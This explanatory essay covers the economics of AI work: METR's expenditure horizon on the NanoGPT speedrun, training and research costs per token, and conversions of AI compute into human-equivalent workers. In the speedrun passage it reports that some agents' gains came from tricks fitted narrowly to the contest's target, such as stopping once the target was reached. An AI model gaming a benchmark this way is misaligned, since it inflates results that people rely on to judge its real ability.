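Time horizons treat each task as either done or not done. Much valuable work has no such finish line, because a programmer can always make software a little faster by spending more time on it. For this kind of work METR proposed the expenditure horizon in July 2026. It is the budget at which a person starts to achieve more than an AI given the same money. METR defines it formally as the largest budget x at which

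AI's score with budget x ≥ human's score with budget x

The expenditure horizon assumes that AI agents are better value than people at small budgets and worse value at large ones, as was the case in earlier tests of AI research skills. If an agent were better value than people at every budget, it would have no expenditure horizon.

Suppose a person charges $2,500 for each 1% improvement, and an agent finds a 1% improvement for $500 and then nothing more. The agent's expenditure horizon is $2,500, because at that level of spending the person achieves the same improvement as the agent. But the buyer should stop paying the agent at $500, which saves $2,000 compared with hiring the person. The expenditure horizon therefore overstates how much to spend on the agent and, in this case, how much the agent saves.

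METR tried the measure on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed standard as quickly as possible on eight H100 chips. Volunteers had cut the time from about 45 minutes in May 2024 to under 2 minutes, in 82 recorded steps. To estimate the cost of this work, METR interviewed two leading contributors, who estimated that six of their improvements had taken about 140 hours in total and produced a 9.8% speedup. METR also had an AI model estimate the effort behind each step, and raised the results to match the contributors' accounts. The two methods gave roughly 16 hours per 1% speedup. At $150 an hour, that is $2,400, which METR rounded to $2,500.

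The contributors included the time they spent on ideas that failed, which was most of their time. But METR's figure leaves out the published research they drew on and about 500 hours that one of them spent over the year thinking and talking about ideas. It also leaves out computing costs, which were only $3,000 to $4,000 per contributor across all their records.

METR then gave each AI agent up to $10,000 and five days to improve on record 78, which took about 86 seconds. The budget covered tokens and the 32 chips each agent used for experiments. Experiments made up about 70% to 90% of the cost of most runs, so token prices had little effect on the result.

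GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 appeared to make progress, but the gains disappeared when METR re-ran their solutions and averaged out random variation in training times. The other four models had expenditure horizons of $600 to $3,300. The best, Claude Opus 4.8, achieved a speedup of about 1.5%, and GPT-5.5 about 1%. At METR's rate, $10,000 of human work would have produced a speedup of about 4%. The speedrun's maintainer judged that only about 60% of Opus 4.8's gain and 50% of GPT-5.5's came from changes worth adopting. Some of the rest came from tricks tailored closely to the contest's target, such as stopping as soon as the model reached it.

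The result is very sensitive to the price of human work:

| Human cost of a 1% speedup | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

At the invented job's rate of $60 an hour, 16 hours would cost $960. The first row would then apply, and Opus 4.8's horizon would be about $120. The $14,400 in the last row is more than the run's $10,000 budget, so that figure depends on what the agent would have achieved with more money.

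An agent that beats a person on a $1,000 budget cannot simply repeat that result with the next $1,000. METR compares research to picking apples from a tree, where agents can reach only the lower branches. Once an agent has picked those, it finds little on a second run, while a person can still climb higher. Record 78 included some improvements made by AI, so the agents may have had fewer easy gains left to find.

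According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, the study also left out the newer models Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Developers have since released several more. Stronger models could reach higher branches, although METR expects horizons to look shorter on problems that other agents have already worked on.

The study also covers only agents working alone, while most researchers use AI as an assistant. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a small pilot in which people spent eight hours speeding up a program that adapts an existing AI model, with help from either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight. At $150 an hour, the newer model saved about $540 of each person's time, before accounting for any difference in token costs. The pilot had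 no group working without AI, so it does not give the saving over a person working alone.

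## Adding the cost of training

Some comparisons add a share of the cost of training the model to the $2.50 that the firm in the invented job pays per attempt. That share can be a few cents or nearly as much as a person charges, depending on how much work the model does in total.

### Spreading the cost over tokens

The formula is the publisher's, with tokens in place of books:

average cost per token = marginal cost per token + fixed cost ÷ total tokens

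Suppose a model costs $1 billion to make and processes 10^15 tokens (a thousand trillion) over its lifetime. Training then adds $1 to the cost of each million tokens, or 50 cents to an attempt that uses 500,000. If the model processes only 10^13 tokens, training adds $100 per million, or $50 per attempt. The last column below adds the training share to the $41.50 cost of an accepted task, which includes checking and redone work.

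| Lifetime tokens | Training cost per million tokens | Training cost per attempt | Cost per accepted task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^13 | $100 | $50 | $91.50 |
| 10^14 | $10 | $5 | $46.50 |
| 10^15 | $1 | $0.50 | $42.00 |
| 10^16 | $0.10 | $0.05 | $41.55 |

If a model handles fewer than about 2.7 × 10^13 tokens, the training share alone would make the AI more expensive than the person, who costs $60. Popular models handle far more than that. At the invented job's price of $5 per million tokens, Anthropic's revenue of $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026 would have paid for about 3.4 × 10^15 tokens across all its models. Training costs of $50 per attempt are realistic only for a model that few people use.

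### What to count

The $1 billion could cover the final training run alone or all the research behind it. Longterm Wiki summarises an Epoch AI analysis that put OpenAI's 2024 compute spending at about $7 billion, with $5 billion for research and development and $2 billion for inference. Probably less than half of the $5 billion went on the final runs of released models, and the rest went on experiments and unreleased models. The cost of the final run is the right figure for estimating what it would cost someone with the same know-how to make the model again. The cost of developing a model to sell also includes the experiments, just as an employer's cost for an accepted task includes the failed attempts.

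Staff are another large cost. Epoch AI used press reports of Anthropic's projections for 2025 to break down about $9.7 billion of expenses. Compute for research and training took $4.1 billion and inference took $2.7 billion. The remaining $2.9 billion covered staff and everything else, which Epoch AI could not separate. Anthropic's fixed cost for the year would be $4.1 billion counting only research and training compute, and up to $7 billion with staff and other expenses included.

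Free users also raise the cost per paid token. Suppose the $1 billion model handles 10^15 tokens, half of them for people who pay nothing, and each million tokens costs $1 to serve. The developer spends $2 billion, which is $2 per million tokens, or $4 per million paid tokens. An economist who wants to know what AI work costs to produce should count all the tokens, because free users get work from the model as well. A developer setting a price should start from the $4 figure and subtract any revenue that free users bring in. OpenAI, for example, has tested advertisements in the free version of ChatGPT, according to Sacra.

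The useful life of a model is the hardest part to estimate. PitchBook (2026), an investment research firm, gives a lead on benchmarks a half-life of 6 to 12 months. Usage need not fade at the same rate, but if it did, a model that started at 10^14 tokens a month would handle

lifetime tokens = starting monthly tokens × half-life in months ÷ 0.693

With a six-month half-life, the total is 8.7 × 10^14 tokens, and spreading the $1 billion over them adds 58 cents to each attempt. With a twelve-month half-life, the total is 1.7 × 10^15 tokens and the added cost is 29 cents.

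### What developers spend

Anthropic's bill for compute and infrastructure came to nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic's compute spending grows about fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. In May, Epoch AI reported testimony by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, triple its 2025 spending.

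The 2025 projections imply that about 60% of Anthropic's compute spending went to research and 40% to serving. OpenAI's serving share was about 29% of spending in 2024 and 44% of computing capacity in September 2025. The two OpenAI figures measure different things, but they suggest that serving's share is growing.

If Anthropic still spent 60% of its compute budget on research in the third quarter of 2026, research compute cost it about $5.9 billion, or 35 cents for each dollar of revenue. A $2.50 attempt would then include about 88 cents for research. Even if the entire compute bill had gone to research, that amount would be $1.45. Allocating research costs by revenue is often better than allocating them by token, because most of an agent's tokens are cached input that sells for very little, and an equal charge per token would assign most of the training cost to them.

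Much of the research counted in the 88 cents will go into models that Anthropic has yet to sell, while the models it sold that quarter came partly from research in 2025. Dividing the $4.1 billion spent on research compute in 2025 by the $33.2 billion of revenue from the first nine months of 2026 gives 12 cents per dollar of revenue, or 31 cents per attempt. That is too low, since research in 2026 also improved the models on sale that year, but it is probably closer than the 88 cents to what those models cost to make.

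Timing also explains how a developer can lose money every year on models that each pay for themselves. Suppose a company spends $1 billion training a model in one year. The next year, the model earns $2 billion after serving costs, while the company spends $4 billion training a successor. The company loses $2 billion that second year, although the first model earned twice what it cost to train. This strategy works as long as each successor sells well. If one doesn't, the company is left with its largest training bill so far.

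### Counting training twice

A buyer who pays $2.50 for an attempt and adds 88 cents for training has probably counted training twice, because the price already covers some or all of it. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Anthropic took in $11.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026 and spent $5.6 billion on compute. *Anthropic's S-1, more on "Mo' Money & Mo' Problems"* (Parekh, 2026) puts the company's operating profit for the quarter at $974 million. Anthropic's customers as a group therefore paid for that quarter's research, staff and computing.

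The third quarter ended in an operating loss of $567 million, but only after about $2 billion in charges for matching donations. OpenAI was much further from covering its costs in 2025, when it took in $13.07 billion and spent $34 billion, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. The table shows what a $2.50 attempt would have to sell for if each company broke even by raising all its prices by the same percentage and lost no customers.

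| Seller and period | Operating costs per dollar of revenue | Break-even price of a $2.50 attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, second quarter of 2026 | $0.92 | $2.29 |
| Anthropic, third quarter of 2026 | $1.03 | $2.58 |
| OpenAI, 2025 | $2.60 | $6.50 |

Part of the gap between the companies comes from their accounting. When a customer buys Claude through a cloud company such as Amazon, Anthropic counts the full price as revenue and records the computing and the cloud company's share as costs. Before 2026, OpenAI counted only its 20% share of such sales and none of the computing, as Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* explains. Anthropic's method would have added the same amount to OpenAI's revenue and costs, bringing the ratio between them closer to one.

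There are two sound ways to calculate the cost of the attempt. One is to use the price the buyer pays. The other is to add a share of training, research and staff costs to the seller's cost of serving the request. The two results differ by the seller's profit or loss. Adding a share of training costs to the price mixes the methods, and is right only for the part of those costs that the price doesn't cover. To get the full cost to society of an attempt on OpenAI's models in 2025, that correction could have been as large as $4. For Anthropic in the third quarter of 2026, it was about 8 cents.

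### Who should include it

An employer choosing today between an AI and a person should leave out the cost of past training, even if the seller is losing money, because the employer benefits from the low price while it lasts. A firm that plans to reorganise a department around that price should consider what happens if it rises. Competition limits this risk, since a buyer facing a steep increase could often switch to an open-weight model slightly behind the best closed ones. *The Epoch Brief* reported in June that Luke Emberson and Jack Edwards of Epoch AI had found a gap of about four months between the best open-weight and closed models since January 2026.

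The cost of adapting a model to an employer's own work counts in the comparison, because the employer has not yet spent that money. If the firm in the invented job paid $30,000 to adapt a model and used it for a year, the adaptation would add $2.50 to each of its 12,000 tasks. That would double the cost of the AI's attempt but still be small next to the $15 check.

A developer must include the cost of training when it decides whether to make a model, but ignore it when it decides whether to keep selling one. Once the model exists, any price above the cost of serving brings in money the developer would otherwise lose. Long contracts for computing capacity lower the minimum acceptable price further. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) reports that Anthropic's filing listed $630 billion of infrastructure deals, of which 70% by value cannot be cancelled. If Anthropic has paid for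 chips that would otherwise stand idle, serving one more request on them costs it very little. An investor, by contrast, has to count all of these costs. Sacra reports that $69.8 billion of Anthropic's commitments fall due in the 12 months after September 2026. That averages about $17.5 billion a quarter, slightly more than the company's revenue in the third quarter.

Forecasters should include the cost of training when their forecast depends on models that don't exist yet. If Epoch AI's price trend continued, the cost of one attempt at the invented job would fall from $2.50 to 19 cents within a year. That is a reasonable guess only if some developer expects to earn back the cost of the model that makes the lower price possible. A forecaster who asks what today's models will do to employment over the same year can leave training out.

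### Increasing returns

Spreading the cost of training over more work lowers the average cost, but only down to the marginal cost. The publisher's average cost per copy, for example, can never fall below $4. Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) argue in *Train once, deploy many*, an Epoch AI article, that AI's average cost can fall further because spending more on training also lowers the cost of running the model.

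Their argument rests on two assumptions about how much an AI system produces with training compute T and inference compute I. The first is that doubling the inference compute doubles output, since the developer can run twice as many copies. The second is that developers can trade one kind of compute for the other. They can train a model for longer so that it needs less computation to do the same work, or use the outputs of a large model to train a smaller, cheaper one. They can also go the other way by training less and having the model reason at greater length, or by generating many answers and picking the best. If cutting training compute by a factor of x takes x^c times as much inference compute to make up for it, the two assumptions together give

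output ∝ I × T^c

Erdil and Besiroglu estimate that c is around 1, with substantial uncertainty. Doubling both kinds of compute multiplies output by 2^(1 + c), which is 4 if c is 1, about 2.8 if c is 0.5, and 2 if c is 0. The table sets c at 1 and starts from their example of a system with 10^26 FLOP of each kind.

| Training (10^26 FLOP) | Inference (10^26 FLOP) | Output | Compute per unit of output (10^26 FLOP) |
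|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 1 |
| 4 | 4 | 16 | 0.5 |

Running more copies of the same model would never bring the compute per unit below 1, the compute needed for one more unit. Scaling up training as well brings it down to 1 after one doubling, and further doublings bring it lower. Economists call this increasing returns to scale, meaning that doubling the inputs more than doubles the output. Human economies get some of the same benefit from research, because a larger population has more researchers and each discovery helps everyone. But human schooling has no equivalent of a better training run, which improves every copy of a model at once.

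The effect cannot continue forever. Developers can typically trade training for inference over only a few orders of magnitude. Erdil and Besiroglu show that the argument still works if training and inference compute grow together and their ratio stays within fixed bounds. But every product needs some minimum amount of computation. For example, no model can generate an original token with less than about one FLOP. At some scale, further training stops helping with a given task, and returns then come only from running more copies. Erdil and Besiroglu also leave out the fall in prices that extra output would cause, and assume that doubling the number of copies always doubles the useful work.

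Under those assumptions, an economy in which AI systems manufacture chips would grow faster and faster, because each doubling of the stock of chips would also double the compute available for training. An earlier review, *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023), lists increasing returns from a scalable AI workforce as one of three ways that automation could speed up economic growth about tenfold. It also assesses nine objections, including regulation and production bottlenecks.

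Anthropic's accounts offer only a loose check on the theory, since revenue is a poor measure of output. Tully reports that the company earned 69 cents per dollar of compute in the last quarter of 2025, which implies about $3 billion of compute for $2 billion of revenue. By the third quarter of 2026, revenue had grown about eightfold and compute spending a little over threefold. Increasing returns would produce this pattern, but so would better algorithms, rising demand and fuller use of existing chips. In the most recent quarter, however, compute spending rose about 76% and revenue only 47%. Anthropic attributed the resulting decline in margin mainly to $5 billion of short-term compute bought at higher prices. Even if using more chips raises output per chip, a company that needs them quickly also pays more for each one.

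### When models go out of date

One objection to treating training as a one-time cost is that developers train repeatedly. If rivals catch up within months, a developer has to keep paying for new models to hold on to its customers, so the cost recurs.

Suppose the $1 billion model earns $2 per million tokens above its serving cost and handles 10^14 tokens a month. The developer recovers $200 million a month and breaks even after five months. If an open-weight rival appears after four months and forces the margin down to 50 cents, the developer has recovered $800 million and needs another four months to recover the rest. If its customers leave in the fifth month, it never recovers the full $1 billion.

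Anthropic faced some of this pressure in its third quarter, when revenue growth fell to 47% from 144% the quarter before. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) attributes the slowdown largely to a period when the company's models compared poorly with rivals' in practical use. Anthropic estimated that price cuts alone lowered its revenue by about $600 million between the two quarters. Sales still rose by more than $5 billion, so its models were losing ground but still had value. Demand for AI as a whole was also growing quickly, and the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic rose from $30 billion at the start of 2026 to $105 billion by August (Epoch AI, 2026). In a market growing that fast, a model can recover its cost even if it is soon replaced.

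Obsolescence weakens the case for increasing returns less than it seems to. A recurring training cost still doesn't depend on the number of copies, so a developer with twice the customers pays half as much per customer each time it replaces its model. Some of the spending also remains useful after the model is replaced, because the next one can reuse the data and methods, and a smaller model can learn from the old one's outputs. Duplication weakens the case more, because when several companies train similar models at the same time, the world pays the fixed cost several times and each company can spread its own cost across only part of the market.

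## Counting AI systems as workers

Once a developer has trained a model, its chips limit how many copies it can run. People who want to know how much work those copies could do often convert them into human-equivalent workers. The basic calculation is a division:

number of workers = compute available for running AI ÷ compute that does one person's work

If a company's chips can generate 1 billion tokens a day, and an AI needs 4 million tokens to do what a person does in a day, the chips can do the work of 250 people.

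Estimates of the available compute are fairly good. Epoch AI was 90% confident that OpenAI had between 800,000 and 1.4 million H100 equivalents in September 2025. Estimates of the compute needed to do one person's work differ by a factor of several hundred, which is why published counts of OpenAI's AI workers range from 100,000 to 80 million.

### Why a running copy is not a worker

A copy of an AI system that runs day and night works as many hours as 4.2 full-time employees. The value of those hours depends on how fast the copy works, how much of its work the employer accepts, and how much supervision it needs.

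How fast AI systems work compared with people depends on the kind of work. Dario Amodei's figure of 10 to 100 times human speed rests on reading and writing, since a model could read a page in a couple of seconds and write one in perhaps 20. *How Many Digital Employees Can Global Compute Power Support?* (2026) counts 6.8 million digital employees and applies the same range, so their output of code and documents could equal that of 68 million to 680 million people. But the paper predicts no such gain when an agent has to click through ordinary desktop software. On OSWorld, a test of that skill, Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded about as often as people did (72.7% of tasks against 72.4%), but agents need 1.4 to 2.7 times as many steps as a person, and each step takes longer as the task goes on.

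Failures and supervision reduce the count further. Suppose one copy in the invented job ran nonstop at five times human speed. In a week it would attempt 840 one-hour tasks, as many as 21 full-time people. The employer would accept 60% of the results, which is the output of 12.6 people. Checking all 840 results at 15 minutes each would take 210 hours, or a full week's work for 5.25 people. The copy would therefore free 7.35 people.

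If the firm had only one person checking, the copy could attempt just 160 tasks a week and would sit idle four-fifths of the time. The firm would get 96 hours of accepted work for 40 hours of checking, which frees 1.4 people. A faster copy would not free more people.

These conversions also apply only to work that the AI can do, while an employee handles whatever the job brings.

### Reusing the training chips

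Because a developer can run a model on the chips that trained it, the size of the training run gives a rough idea of how many copies are possible. Tom Davidson, a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, made this calculation for OpenAI's GPT-4. He assumed that training took 3 × 10^25 FLOP over 115 days:

3 × 10^25 FLOP ÷ (115 × 86,400 seconds) = 3 × 10^18 FLOP per second

Generating one token takes roughly two operations for each of the model's parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts. Davidson inferred that GPT-4 had about 500 billion parameters, so a token would take 10^12 FLOP and the chips could generate 3 million tokens a second. If each copy generates 10 tokens a second, the chips could run 300,000 copies.

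At ten tokens a second, each copy would think about as fast as a person. Running nonstop, the 300,000 copies would work as many hours as about 1.3 million full-time employees.

Chips usually work less efficiently when they run a model than when they train it, because customers' requests arrive unevenly and are hard to process together. Davidson's method assumes the efficiency is the same. AI 2027 assumes that a leading company's chips reach 30% to 40% of their theoretical speed overall, but only about 10% when serving customers. If the GPT-4 chips had the same gap, they could run 75,000 to 100,000 copies.

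Davidson also projected the number of copies for later generations of GPT, assuming that each would have ten times the parameters and ten times the training data of the last. Training compute would then grow 100-fold and the compute needed per token tenfold, so each generation's training chips could run ten times as many copies, or 3 million for GPT-5 and 30 million for GPT-6. But Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 uses only 50 to 300 billion parameters for each token, fewer than Davidson's figure for GPT-4. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, came closer in 2024 by assuming that the compute needed per token would stay flat. He projected that the developer of the first AI able to do any human professional's work could run perhaps 100 million human-equivalents.

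### Comparing chips with a brain

The brain method ignores how any particular model works and divides the available compute by an estimate of the brain's computing power. Epoch AI uses 10^15 FLOP per second for the brain. It puts OpenAI's inference in September 2025 at about 10^25 FLOP a day, which assumes 480,000 H100 equivalents running at 5% to 30% of their theoretical speed. A brain working all day would perform 8.64 × 10^19 FLOP, so

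10^25 ÷ (8.64 × 10^19) = 116,000

which Epoch AI rounds to 100,000 workers. It calls this about 500 times smaller than its own main estimate of 7 million. That is an error, since 7 million is 70 times 100,000.

Much of the remaining gap comes from counting hours differently. The brain method assumes workers who think 24 hours a day, while Epoch AI's main estimate assumes an eight-hour day. Converting 116,000 nonstop brains into people who work 40 hours a week gives about 490,000 workers, which is one-fourteenth of the main estimate and just inside its uncertainty range.

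Nobody knows the brain's computing power with any precision. In a 2023 report, Davidson supposed that human-level AI might need 10^16 FLOP per second, which would reduce the figure of 116,000 to about 12,000.

A more serious problem is that GPT-5 does not use compute as the brain method assumes. At Epoch AI's estimate of 100 to 600 billion FLOP per token, 10^15 FLOP per second would let GPT-5 generate between 1,700 and 10,000 tokens per second, while a person thinks roughly eight tokens' worth of words per second. The brain method therefore counts far fewer workers than a method that treats GPT-5's tokens as equal to human thoughts. It could still work for a hypothetical AI that needs as much computation as a brain to do the same work, but it is of little use for models already on sale.

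### Converting thought into tokens

Epoch AI also counts workers by comparing the tokens OpenAI generates with the words that go through a person's mind. It estimated OpenAI's daily output in two ways:

- **From the chips:** 10^25 FLOP a day, at 100 to 600 billion FLOP per token, gives roughly 10 to 100 trillion tokens.
- **From usage:** ChatGPT sent about 4 billion messages a day. At 4,000 tokens each, with another quarter added for business customers who pay by the token, that is 20 trillion tokens.

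Combining the two, Epoch AI settled on a median of 19 trillion tokens a day. To find how many tokens a person gets through, it used a thinking speed of 380 words a minute, because people think many more words than they speak or write. Over an eight-hour day that is 182,400 words, or about 240,000 tokens:

19 trillion ÷ 240,000 = about 80 million workers

The assumed speed of human thought affects the count only a little. AI 2027 equates 50 times human speed with 500 words a second, which implies that a person thinks 10 words a second, or 600 a minute. Using that speed would lower the count to about 50 million.

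The assumption that one model token is worth one token of human thought matters much more. GPT-5 can translate a text with far fewer tokens than a person would need if they thought at 380 words a minute, so for translation even 80 million is too low. Agents, by contrast, use many more tokens than one would expect from their results. Quartz (2026) reports a study from Stanford's Digital Economy Lab in which coding agents used 1,000 times as many tokens as ordinary chat or reasoning about code. In *AI agents use 5x more tokens than humans as cached prompts explode*, Downing (2026) reports that agents accounted for 7.3 trillion tokens and people for 1.4 trillion on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many companies' models. Most of the agents' tokens were text they had already read.

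Anyone using published token totals therefore needs to know whether they include input. The 19 trillion is an estimate of tokens generated. Google's models, which Epoch AI uses as a comparison, reportedly processed 980 trillion tokens in July 2025, or about 32 trillion a day. At 240,000 tokens per person per day, that would equal 132 million workers. If 90% of those tokens were text the models had already read, as in the coding-agent data used for the invented job, excluding them would reduce the count to 13 million.

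### Tokens per hour of human work

Epoch AI's other token method starts from the finished task. Epoch estimates that GPT-5 needs 100,000 to 1 million tokens to do work that takes a human an hour on METR's software tasks. Eight hours of such work would take 800,000 to 8 million tokens, so 19 trillion tokens a day could do the work of 2.4 million to 24 million people.

I find this method more convincing than thinking speed because it measures how much text the model needs to get a result. A model that reasons at great length gets credit only for the work it finishes. But the results depend heavily on the tasks. Software problems that a program can score are among the things AI does best, and there is no reason to expect the same token use in nursing or law.

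The number of workers also depends on which people the AI is compared with. METR's human times come from people who are new to the project and can be many times slower than its regular staff. If experienced staff would do the work five times faster than the people METR timed, the same tokens would equal the work of only 480,000 to 4.8 million experienced staff.

### Seven million digital workers

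Epoch AI combined its two token methods and got a median estimate of 7 million digital workers, with a 90% confidence interval from 400,000 to about 300 million. The median is close to the middle of the task-based range and far below the 80 million estimated from thinking speed.

| Method | Compute or tokens for one worker | Chips | Workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reused training chips | 10 tokens a second | GPT-4's training run | 300,000 copies |
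| Brain | 10^15 FLOP per second, day and night | OpenAI's inference, 2025 | About 100,000 |
| Thinking speed | 240,000 tokens a day | OpenAI's inference, 2025 | 80 million |
| Tokens per task | 800,000 to 8 million tokens a day | OpenAI's inference, 2025 | 2.4 to 24 million |
| Epoch AI's combination | A mixture of the two token methods | OpenAI's inference, 2025 | 7 million (400,000 to 300 million) |

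The upper end of that interval is 750 times the lower end. OpenAI's digital workforce could have been anywhere from a fifth to more than 100 times the size of the world's largest employer, which has 2.1 million staff.

Epoch AI says that OpenAI could not have filled 7 million jobs. The estimate covers only the tasks that AI could already do, and it does not account for how fast the copies run. Epoch AI expects the count to become more meaningful as AI takes on more kinds of work. Eventually the count might understate AI's economic effect, because AI could do things that no person can.

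The estimate of 7 million is now more than a year old. Epoch AI has since calculated that the power capacity OpenAI disclosed for its data centres corresponds to about 1.7 million H100 equivalents, up from 1.1 million. If everything else is unchanged, that would raise the estimate to about 11 million.

Chip counts based on FLOP may also understate the growth, because running an agent takes memory and communication between chips as well as arithmetic. Li (2026) introduces an index that includes all three in *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*. In *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, Li reports that capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year by that index, while compute capacity grew 2.6-fold. The growth in compute was somewhat below the average of about 3.3-fold a year since 2022 that Emberson reports in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*.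 If OpenAI's capacity had grown at the industry's rates, 7 million workers would have become 32 million in a year by Li's index and 18 million by compute alone.

### Speed or number of copies

An AI company can use the same chips to run many slow copies or a few fast ones. AI 2027 explains the trade-off with a forecast of 1,000 specialised chips in 2027 and a model with 10 trillion parameters.

To generate each token, a chip has to read from memory the model's parameters, which take up 5 terabytes, and a stored record of the text each copy is working on. It reads the parameters once for all the copies it is running together, so running more copies means less parameter reading per copy. But each copy has its own record, so the chip has more records to read as the number of copies grows.

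In the forecast, each chip can hold the parameters and the records of 440 copies, 16 terabytes in total. The chip can read 720 terabytes a second, so it reads all 16 terabytes 45 times a second and each copy generates 45 tokens a second. At the other extreme, the company spreads the model over ten chips and runs only ten copies on them. The chips then have to read 5.3 terabytes for each token and can together read 7,200 terabytes a second, so each copy generates about 1,350 tokens a second.

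The last two columns below use the 380 words a minute from Epoch AI's estimate, or 8.4 tokens a second.

| Setting for 1,000 chips | Copies | Tokens per second, each copy | Tokens per second, all copies | Speed against a person | People thinking at the same time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Many copies | 440,000 | 45 | 19.8 million | 5 times | 2.3 million |
| Fast copies | 1,000 | 1,350 | 1.35 million | 160 times | 160,000 |

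Making each copy 30 times faster reduces total output to about a fifteenth. This is worse for the invented job, because its 1,000 tasks are separate and can all run at once, but it can be better for work in which every step depends on the one before. A chain of reasoning that would take a person 1,000 hours would take about eight days at 45 tokens a second and a little over six hours at 1,350.

A count of AI copies means little without their speed. The testing firm Artificial Analysis accounts for speed in its AA-AgentPerf benchmark, which replays real coding sessions on a computer system to find how many agents the system can run at once while each meets targets for speed and response time. The firm reports the result as agents per megawatt.

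AI 2027 expects a leading company to choose a point between many slow copies and a few fast ones. For early 2027, it forecasts 300,000 copies at about 20 times human thinking speed, using 6% of the company's compute. It expects a later shift towards speed because extra copies add less and less to research. Its quarterly figures end 2027 with 600,000 copies at 430 tokens a second, equivalent to the thinking of about 20 million people. The forecast's summary gives a million copies at 50 times human speed, equivalent to 50 million people, which is more than twice the quarterly estimate for the same period.

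### Agents on the chips of 2025 to 2027

In October 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the memory in chips shipped worldwide through 2027 could run 33 to 171 million agents at the same time on leading models.

Li and Bye explain a method for estimating how many AI agents could run at once. It starts with projected shipments of high-bandwidth memory from 2025 to 2027, because this fast memory, which sits next to the processor, limits how many AI chips manufacturers can make. The method calculates how many chips equivalent to Nvidia's GB300 the memory would supply, then multiplies this by the number of agents each chip can run at once. Delays in building data centres could postpone the chips' use.

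The number of agents depends heavily on the model. Stewart (2026), in the October 8 issue of *The Epoch Brief*, estimates that the chips could run 30 to 60 million agents using Claude Fable 5, or 1.9 billion using DeepSeek V4 Pro, a cheaper Chinese model. Agents on the cheaper model may not be able to do the same work, so the extra 1.8 billion are not a larger workforce for every purpose.

If each agent works as many hours as 4.2 full-time employees, the 33 to 171 million agents would match the working hours of about 140 to 720 million full-time employees. Counting only hours, Li and Bye compare that with roughly 100 million knowledge workers in the United States.

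Checking alone could be a serious limit. If all those agents worked at human speed, with the acceptance rate and checking time of the invented job, each hour of work attempted would take 15 minutes to check. Agents working the hours of 140 million people would then need 35 million full-time checkers. Agents working the hours of 720 million would need 180 million, more than all the knowledge workers in the United States. After subtracting the checkers' time, the agents would free between 49 million and 252 million people. Agents that worked faster than people would need even more checkers.

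The October estimate of 33 to 171 million agents is also much larger than the 7 million because it counts what every company's chips could run by the end of 2027 if they did nothing else. The 7 million comes from the tokens OpenAI was generating in 2025. Companies will use many of their chips for training and experiments. If only a fifth of the 2027 compute ran agents for paying customers, there would be 7 to 34 million of them.

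Li and Bye use that one-fifth share to estimate that, at current token prices, the agents would bring in between $2.6 trillion and $5.3 trillion a year. Dividing this revenue by the hours the agents would run gives roughly $9 to $92 per agent-hour, depending on which end of the revenue range goes with which end of the hours range. Even at $92 an hour, an agent could cost less for the same work than a $60-an-hour employee if it did several hours of the employee's work in each hour.

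There may not be enough customers at those prices. If the leading developers' revenue kept growing fivefold a year, it would reach only about $1 trillion by the end of 2027. Duane McMullen, a reader of the article, objected that current prices are a poor guide because they have been halving every quarter. Lower prices would reduce the revenue needed to keep the agents busy, but someone would still have to find useful work for them.

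### The invented job, counted in people

The invented job uses 500 million tokens a month. A person who works 20 eight-hour days a month gets through 4.8 million tokens at thinking speed, so by that method the AI does the work of 104 people, even though the whole job takes about six people.

The gap has two main causes. First, if the agents' token use resembles that of the coding agents priced earlier, about 449 million of the tokens are cached text that the agents read again. Leaving those tokens out lowers the count to 10.6 people. Second, the AI processes many more tokens in an hour-long task than a person thinks in an hour.

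Counting copies gives a very different answer. Each attempt generates about 18,000 output tokens, which takes 400 seconds at 45 tokens a second. Excluding the time the agents spend reading and using tools, all 1,000 attempts take 111 hours, so a single copy could finish the month's work in under five days.

| Way of counting | Calculation | Full-time people |
|---|---|---|
| All tokens, at thinking speed | 500 million ÷ 4.8 million | 104 |
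| The same, without cached text | 51 million ÷ 4.8 million | 10.6 |
| Work attempted | 1,000 hours ÷ 160 | 6.3 |
| Work accepted | 600 hours ÷ 160 | 3.8 |
| Work accepted, minus checking | 350 hours ÷ 160 | 2.2 |
| Hours that one copy runs | 111 hours ÷ 160 | 0.7 |

The employer should use the figure of 2.2, because only that row shows how much staff time the AI frees. It frees 350 hours, which is the 600 hours of accepted work minus 250 hours of checking.

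The same correction would shrink the larger estimates. If every attempt in Epoch AI's task-based method had the invented job's acceptance rate and checking time, the range of 2.4 to 24 million workers would fall to between 0.8 and 8.4 million.

A count based on tokens can even fall as AI improves. If a new model did the invented job equally well with half the tokens, the thinking-speed count would drop from 104 people to 52, while the firm would still free 350 hours. If the firm instead halved the checking time, that count would stay at 104, but the freed time would rise to 475 hours, the equivalent of 3 people.

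## Forecasting when employers replace staff with AI

In the invented job, AI frees about 350 hours of staff time a month, and an accepted task costs $18.50 less than it would if people did all the work. Before the firm saves any money, someone has to connect the AI to its software, write the instructions, design the checks and train the staff. That work costs roughly the same for a hundred tasks as for a hundred thousand, so the amount of work an employer has partly determines when it replaces staff.

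### The break-even rule

An employer gains from switching to AI if

saving per accepted task × tasks per month × months of use > cost of setting up

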